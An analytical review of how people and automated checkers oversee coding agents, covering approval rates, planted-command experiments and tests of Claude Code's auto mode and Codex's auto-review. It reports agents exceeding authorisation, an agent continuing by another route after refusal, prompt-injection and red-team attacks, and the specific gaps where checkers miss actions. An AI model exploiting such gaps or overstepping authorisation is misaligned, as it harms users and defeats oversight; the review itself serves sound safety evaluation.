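The averages don't establish that the people who turned off approval prompts are the ones watching the agent. If experienced users let 40% of their turns run without approval and never looked at them, but interrupted 15% of the other turns, the overall interruption rate would still be 9%.

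The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it published in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent this heavily may have trusted it more than casual users did from their first week, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

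Knowledge of the task also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to an average of about ten actions overall, about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions, and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

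Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. A prompt led to about five actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. After Anthropic accounted for differences such as the kind and value of the work, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from those other differences.

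Sessions with more expert users also went better. Novice sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions where something went wrong, 19% of novice sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the rest. This suggests that a long unsupervised stretch is safer when the user can tell if the result is wrong. But Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look like a novice.

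### When the agent stops to ask

Agents also limit their own freedom by asking questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

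People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others did so because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with preventing harm.

Claude asks more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty but doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. Suppose ten in every 100 hard tasks contain a misunderstanding that a question would fix. An agent that asks about those ten tasks would fix every misunderstanding, while one that asks about ten tasks at random would fix one on average. Both agents ask equally often, so we can't tell from the rate of questions which one asks when it should.

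Hard tasks also give an agent more occasions to ask questions. If a hard task takes five times as many actions as an easy one, an agent that asks twice as many questions on the hard task is asking fewer per action. Some questions also require no judgement. For example, an agent without a password has to ask for one, even if it judges risk poorly.

In contrast, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). They note that the share of agent stops was much lower than Anthropic had reported. Different definitions may explain part of this, because Baumann and colleagues appear to count only uses of a special question tool, which would miss questions in ordinary replies. Their volunteers may also work differently from other users, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes the logging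 software.

Users objected to the agent's work far more often than the agent asked about it. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. If the agent had asked a question first, it could have prevented some of these objections, but not those about ordinary bugs. To judge whether the agent asked at the right times, researchers would have to check how many objections came from misunderstandings it could have recognised.

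### Risk and autonomy on the API

For the API sample, Anthropic had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Most calls were low-risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

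That 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample. At that average rate, the 240-call run in the earlier example would contain about two, but irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs. For example, an agent that answers customers may make one in every run, while an agent that edits code may make none all day.

The averages don't show how many irreversible calls had nobody involved, which is the most important number for safety. If people were involved equally often in reversible and irreversible calls, about 2,200 irreversible calls in the sample would have had nobody involved. The actual number could be close to zero if companies always review such calls, or as high as 8,000 if they never do. People were involved in 67% of calls for more complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

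Averaging the scores within each group can also hide dangerous calls. A group of 1,000 calls could have an average risk of 2 even if ten of them scored 10, as long as the rest averaged about 1.9. Anthropic excluded groups with too few calls or customers, so an unusual and dangerous use might not appear. Because it sampled individual calls, an agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times as much as one that makes a single large payment.

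Among Anthropic's examples, the group with the highest average risk scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. In this group, agents built hidden ways to steal the keys that give access to software services. Anthropic expects many of the riskiest groups were security tests, but it couldn't tell tests from real use. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, so the overall averages may be a poor guide to finance or medicine.

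### Permission settings in mid-2026

Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic says that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. It doesn't make clear which users these percentages cover. If they cover all active users, nearly half of active users have effectively turned off approval for shell commands, but if they cover only users with a rule, about a quarter of active users have.

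Sixty-two percent of users had at least once bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. More significantly, users started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed, removing the prompts before seeing what the agent would do.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users also set broad rules, letting Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". Even at the company that builds Codex, these users found the default checks too burdensome to keep.

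Anthropic's June figures predate the August switch to auto mode. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow any program and sends the commands they would have allowed to the second model for review. The rules apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

Some users give agents less freedom when the stakes are higher. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when an agent is changing live infrastructure. The engineer at Nuro who ran an agent overnight switches back to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. Magnussen, who manages Garner Health's engineering platform, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three check more closely when a mistake would affect live systems or other people, which is where the earlier calculations suggest asking for approval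 is most worthwhile. But Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they may be more careful than most.

### Nine times longer between interruptions

Vorwerck's ninefold figure for auto mode covers all Claude Code usage, but the article doesn't define "interruption", give the underlying lengths or say whether the comparison adjusts for differences between users.

Auto mode could produce a ninefold increase in the average time an agent works between stops, even if users delegate the same jobs and the agent does them in the same way. Suppose an agent under the old default stops nine times an hour, eight times for permission and once for another reason, such as a question about the task. Auto mode removes the eight permission stops, so the average stretch grows from under seven minutes to an hour.

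OpenAI reports a much larger change for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues say sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with automated review. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting, but with automated review only three led the agent to stop and ask the user. OpenAI counts only stops for approval, while Anthropic's figure may include stops that automated approval doesn't affect, so the larger change doesn't mean that Codex gained more autonomy than Claude Code.

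Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of Cursor chats under automated approval had at least one interruption. A chat may contain anywhere from one action to several hundred, so this figure can't be converted into the time or number of actions between interruptions.

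## Experiments on people who review an agent's actions

Usage records show how often people approve an agent's actions, but not how many dangerous actions they would catch. An experimenter can measure this by planting a dangerous action and recording who approves it. Anthropic reported such an experiment, with 1,053 paid testers, in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

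A research vendor recruited testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

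The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
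| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the number of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 937 to 943. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate they would have refused about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, the loss of attention described earlier. But fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

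Some of the decline may come from differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more of them, so the testers who had already seen 50 may have been less careful from the beginning.

### Which conclusions survive

The testers had nothing to lose, and it may be reasonable to approve a command that deletes everything in a test environment that contains nothing of value. A developer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. However, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

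Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it commissioned the study and sells the product that did better. It describes the participants as professional testers in the text, but as developers in a chart caption that Willison quotes. This matters because someone who rarely reads shell commands could miss a danger that a developer would recognise.

The commands were plainly dangerous, which makes the testers' low score more striking but auto mode's high score less informative. Many overeager actions, such as deleting branches on a shared server, are dangerous only because they go beyond what the user meant. The study doesn't show how well people or auto mode would catch those. Its comparison also omits the false-positive rate, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

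The experiment still shows that people working through routine prompts can approve most of the dangerous commands they see, even obvious ones, and that an automated check can catch far more of the same commands. Chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the share that testers caught is only about 11.5% to 15.7%. Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many, they would catch only 41%. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that auto mode still missed 11%.

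The study doesn't establish that developers at work have a 13.6% catch rate, or that people review badly in general. Approving commands one by one is only part of supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A developer who would approve a bad command might still prevent it with a limit set in advance.

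### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This may be because people review more carefully when an agent asks less often and about larger decisions.

These percentages can't show that, because they don't measure how many bad prompts or plans people catch. If 3% of prompts and 39% of plans deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would produce the same figures. Plans probably deserve rejection more often. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for a change. Plans also arrive before work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, and they are usually easier to read than a shell command. The people who ask for plans may be more careful than other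 users.

Frequent approval doesn't show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving, so it warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that they want the system to make the same decision in future. One practitioner who did refuse several requests found that the agent continued by another route, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

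Some prompts don't contain enough information for anyone to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Describing the command's effect might help a reviewer with that prompt, but asking less often wouldn't.

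### An experiment with fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether fewer prompts lead to better review. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

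One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
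| Model filters the actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model's filter sent participants all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones, so it was well suited to helping them concentrate. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight when every action needed their approval, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions.

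The group that wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then, when asked, approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Their rules allowed only another 15 to run automatically. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling didn't show how well they were protected. Yan couldn't determine why the rule-writers approved so many actions. Later recruits all joined this group instead of being assigned at random, but the result was similar without them.

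This is evidence that fewer prompts aren't enough, but it isn't a test of approval fatigue. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the participants' own money and messages weren't at risk. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In each group, at least 84% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome even if they hadn't requested it.

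Yan's participants refused unrequested actions far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's sessions were shorter, unrequested actions were common, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount. Any of these differences could have helped. Yan also varied the number of decisions but not how much each one covered, so the study doesn't show whether people catch more harmful steps when they review plans. To test this, researchers could randomly assign users to see the same harmful step in either a plan or a command prompt, and compare how many catch it.

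### What helps people find errors in a finished run

A person who leaves an agent working overnight has to judge the result in the morning. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this kind of review using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

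In the opening study, participants ran three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and read a log with screenshots. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. Six times, the agent estimated a youth ticket price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another case, a participant believed a log that showed three items in the shopping cart when there were only two.

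The next study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task, versus six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the differences.

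Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which helps explain why they missed the error. An agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong number. The flowchart showed the order of steps but not whether the agent had carried out each one correctly. Listing assumptions drew attention to choices that could be missed by looking at the steps alone, such as pricing a museum membership on the assumption that it didn't need to cover guests.

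For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
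| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either interface. They seemed to catch them faster with the new one, but the study was so small that the true time saving could be zero. The new interface also made people more confident when they missed an error, which could lead them to act on a wrong answer without checking it again.

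The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Many participants also repeated parts of the task in their own browsers, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. They said they wouldn't usually put that much effort into checking everyday work.

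### Whether supervision wears away skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automation itself causes reviewers to lose the skill to recognise mistakes: "oversight degrades the overseer". Unlike tiredness, this loss can't be fixed with rest.

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill and knowledge matter most.

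Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. A developer who delegates most coding gets less practice at finding faults, but still has to find the ones the agent missed. The developer may also come to rely on shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

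They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, approvals from tired reviewers will count as signs of good work. The agents may then learn to write confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely.

This position paper's evidence includes studies of older automation, research on people writing essays with chatbots, and accounts by developers, but no study that follows the same people for months as they supervise agents. The experiments by Anthropic, Yan and Grunde-McLaughlin's team didn't measure changes in skill over time either. It is reasonable to expect people to lose skills they don't practise, but nobody has shown how quickly that happens to people who supervise agents, or how many more errors they miss as a result.

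Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their remedies include:

- Making people think before they approve. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what assumption their approval rests on.
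- Using their attention sparingly. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, while software checks anything that doesn't require judgement.
- Testing the reviewers. An employer could plant known errors, called canaries, and see who catches them. Missed canaries could prompt a break or more training.
- Maintaining skill and independence. Staff could regularly work without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs, and the person who reviews the work shouldn't benefit from approving it.

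Testing with canaries is the same method Anthropic's experiment used, so a company could use it to measure its own reviewers' catch rate and decide when an agent should ask before acting. The company would need about 100 canaries to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

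One reply to their argument is that automated review can handle routine decisions so people can concentrate on the ones that matter. Anthropic takes roughly this position, since it makes auto mode the default but advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also want software to do some of the checking. But Bainbridge's problem remains, because people would have to judge the hardest cases with little practice on easier ones.

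How serious this is depends on which routine work the automation replaces. Clicking through permission prompts doesn't seem to be useful practice, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing more prompts. A developer who gives up those prompts but still writes and debugs code probably loses little skill, but one who also delegates the coding could lose much more.

### Calm Agent and occasional attention

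*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface for people who are busy with something else and only look in on an agent occasionally. While a task is running, they can delegate by describing or revising a goal, adjust the task with a button or other control, or check its current state without giving an instruction.

All three use a stored record of the task's goal, limits, current state, available actions and history. Someone who returns after an hour can check the task's progress without rereading a conversation. The record might also keep early instructions visible, such as an order to leave the billing records alone, even if the agent's summary dropped them.

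Jin and colleagues built a desktop prototype called Orvlet, which shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The labels fade after three seconds without activity, unless the task needs attention. If the agent needs information, its question stays at the edge of the screen until the user reads or dismisses it.

The paper doesn't test its proposal in a user study. Its four demonstrations involve playing music, showing clocks and a countdown, looking up a software project's popularity and comparing two share prices. Mistakes in these tasks would do little harm, and a user could spot most of them at a glance. The design also leaves open how to handle questions from several tasks at once. Grouping the questions would interrupt the user less often but could delay an urgent question.

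Helping users return to a task doesn't necessarily help them notice the agent's mistakes. A short, tidy status display could even act like the checklist in Grunde-McLaughlin's study, which made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. Researchers could test this by planting mistakes in long background tasks and measuring how many of the mistakes users find when they return, how long this takes and how much it disrupts their main work.

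## Tests of automated approval

The second model in automated approval doesn't tire as a session goes on, but it makes its own mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has described its design in detail and outside researchers have tested it.

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that it might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as Claude Code's starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

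### How auto mode checks an action

Most actions never reach the second model. Auto mode allows anything that can't change the user's files or systems, such as reading or searching files, and anything covered by a narrow rule the user has written. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits through version control. The second model, or checker, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and subagent launches.

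The checker works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons through it step by step and makes the final decision. Otherwise, the action runs. This limits the extra computation to flagged actions.

The checker's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or running code copied from an unknown project. By default it trusts only the project the agent is working on, so it treats an upload to the company's own storage as a transfer to an outsider until someone adds that storage to the settings.

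The checker also has to decide whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the closest name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user never named that job and it could have belonged to someone else.

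The checker bases this decision on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because one such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could lead it to allow something it should block. It also doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, because they could contain an outsider's planted instructions (prompt injection). The agent still has to read the results, so a separate filter scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.

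Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. Including the explanations and results made it worse at judging overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with the explanations and results gave the lowest miss rate, but the checker then blocked things users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

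When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After a wrong block, the agent therefore usually needs only one more attempt, and an overnight run can continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. If the agent is running as a background process with nobody to ask, the process ends.

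A subagent treats the lead agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so a task nobody requested would look authorised. The checker therefore examines the task when the lead agent hands it over. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read misled it, but by then the checker can only attach a warning.

### Error rates by stage

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

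| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reverses most of the first stage's false blocks, but also some of its correct ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are dangerous. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the real proportion.

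| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The second stage avoids 809 false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. If each false block costs only a ten-cent retry, the second stage saves about $80. That saving isn't worth it if the extra dangerous action would delete a database.

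But each false block costs more when there are many of them. The run of 240 tool calls in the earlier example would have about 20 false blocks with the first stage alone, enough to hand control back to a person, and about one with both stages. If each false block took $10 of someone's time instead, avoiding 809 of them would save about $8,000. Users would also have a reason to turn off a check that kept stopping harmless work.

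Even with both stages, five blocks in six would be wrong in this example. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, 48 blocks in 49 would be wrong. So the number of blocks is poor evidence of how much harm auto mode prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a block and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure.

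The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

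In *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message contained the instruction for it. This is reasonable if the user understands the consequences, but it offers little protection when a user asks for something harmful by mistake. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the checker should refuse even at the user's request.

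Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The August study of 1,053 testers suggests that few people keep reviewing that carefully for long.

### The evidence behind the August default

The tester study used planted commands. To compare the two kinds of approval in real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

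Among flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of manual ones involved harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was rated 7 or higher in severity. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the difference could come from which sessions the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has the same number of sessions, including 50 with serious unrequested harm, and the system flags all 100 of these. If it also flags 750 other manual sessions and 2,050 other auto mode sessions, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer, because a longer session contains more that might trigger a flag.

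Users also chose which mode to use. If many of them switch to manual approval for live infrastructure, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But auto sessions could include more of it if people use auto mode for longer and harder jobs. A random sample of all sessions would fix the flagging problem, but removing the bias from users' choices would require assigning modes at random.

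Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attack the checker. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the checker more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

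The separate set is the better test, because Anthropic could have tuned the checker to the attacks it had already seen. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, the changes cut it to about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks increased, so the checker may have caught more attacks only because it became stricter.

The third test concerned prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks, ten times each, on coding agents with access to a browser. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

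| Agent | With automated approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so auto mode had little left to prevent. If the 0.09% is an average over the three models tested with auto mode, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. OpenAI's automated approval made a much larger difference, reducing successful attacks from about 137 to 42 out of 720. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist this kind of attack, but it provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

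Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. But repeated attempts at the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, and with only 72 independent cases the upper limit would be about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker kept adapting to the current system. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, which may have changed the figures for Codex.

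Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Willison (2026) reported that the outside security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in small trials later in August.

### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they are worded, how many items they could cover and whether they involve important systems.

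A fixed rule determines what each request authorises. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises the agent to cancel only that user's job for that ticket, although the system also lists similar jobs that must keep running. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on simulated systems, so its mistakes did no damage.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-positive rate of 20%.

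Auto mode's design explains part of this. The simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, and the agent often changed those files directly. Auto mode doesn't send such edits to the checker.

| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the checker | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| Edits in the project folder | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81% |

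If the checker had missed only 17% of the 91 actions it received, as in Anthropic's test, it would have let through about 15. The overall miss rate would still have been 47%, because the checker never received the other 51 edits. So a little under half of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that skipped the checker. The rest comes from its poorer performance on the actions it did receive.

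That poorer performance isn't surprising, because the cases were harder. AmPermBench puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the checker has to work out which job the user meant. Most of the misses in Anthropic's own test came from this kind of decision. The decision is also harder when the checker can't see the results of the agent's actions, since one of those results, the list of jobs, may be the only place that shows who owns each job.

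Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable and don't contradict each other. Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to ordinary coding, where most edits are reversible. AmPermBench is more relevant to an agent that manages shared jobs or stored data, especially if it can change them by editing project files. Neither figure gives the miss rate for any particular company's work.

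More explicit requests didn't reliably lower the miss rate, which was 81% for the most explicit requests, 73% for slightly less explicit ones and 88% for the vaguest. On the more important systems, auto mode's miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%. It seems to have flagged more actions overall without getting much better at telling unauthorised actions from authorised ones.

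Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent with no approval at all. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 under auto mode. They ran each task only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Excluding file deletion, the miss rate would be 64%, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A model labelled which actions were authorised, and its labels matched a human reviewer's in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The results date from April 2026, before Anthropic began giving the checker more information about the project.

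### OpenAI's reviewer in Codex

OpenAI released its own form of automated approval, auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and anything the sandbox allows runs without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as connecting to a website or changing a file outside the permitted folders.

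The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. Unlike auto mode's checker, it receives the visible messages of the agent it reviews and the results of that agent's actions, and it can look up missing information. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The additional information gives the reviewer more context for judging what a request will affect, but it also includes material that auto mode withholds because it might mislead the checker.

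If the reviewer refuses an action, the agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

In OpenAI's illustrative sample, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

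Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, which they treat as a measure of usability. The 0.9% it refused isn't quite a false-positive rate, because people approve some dangerous actions and a few of the refusals may have been correct.

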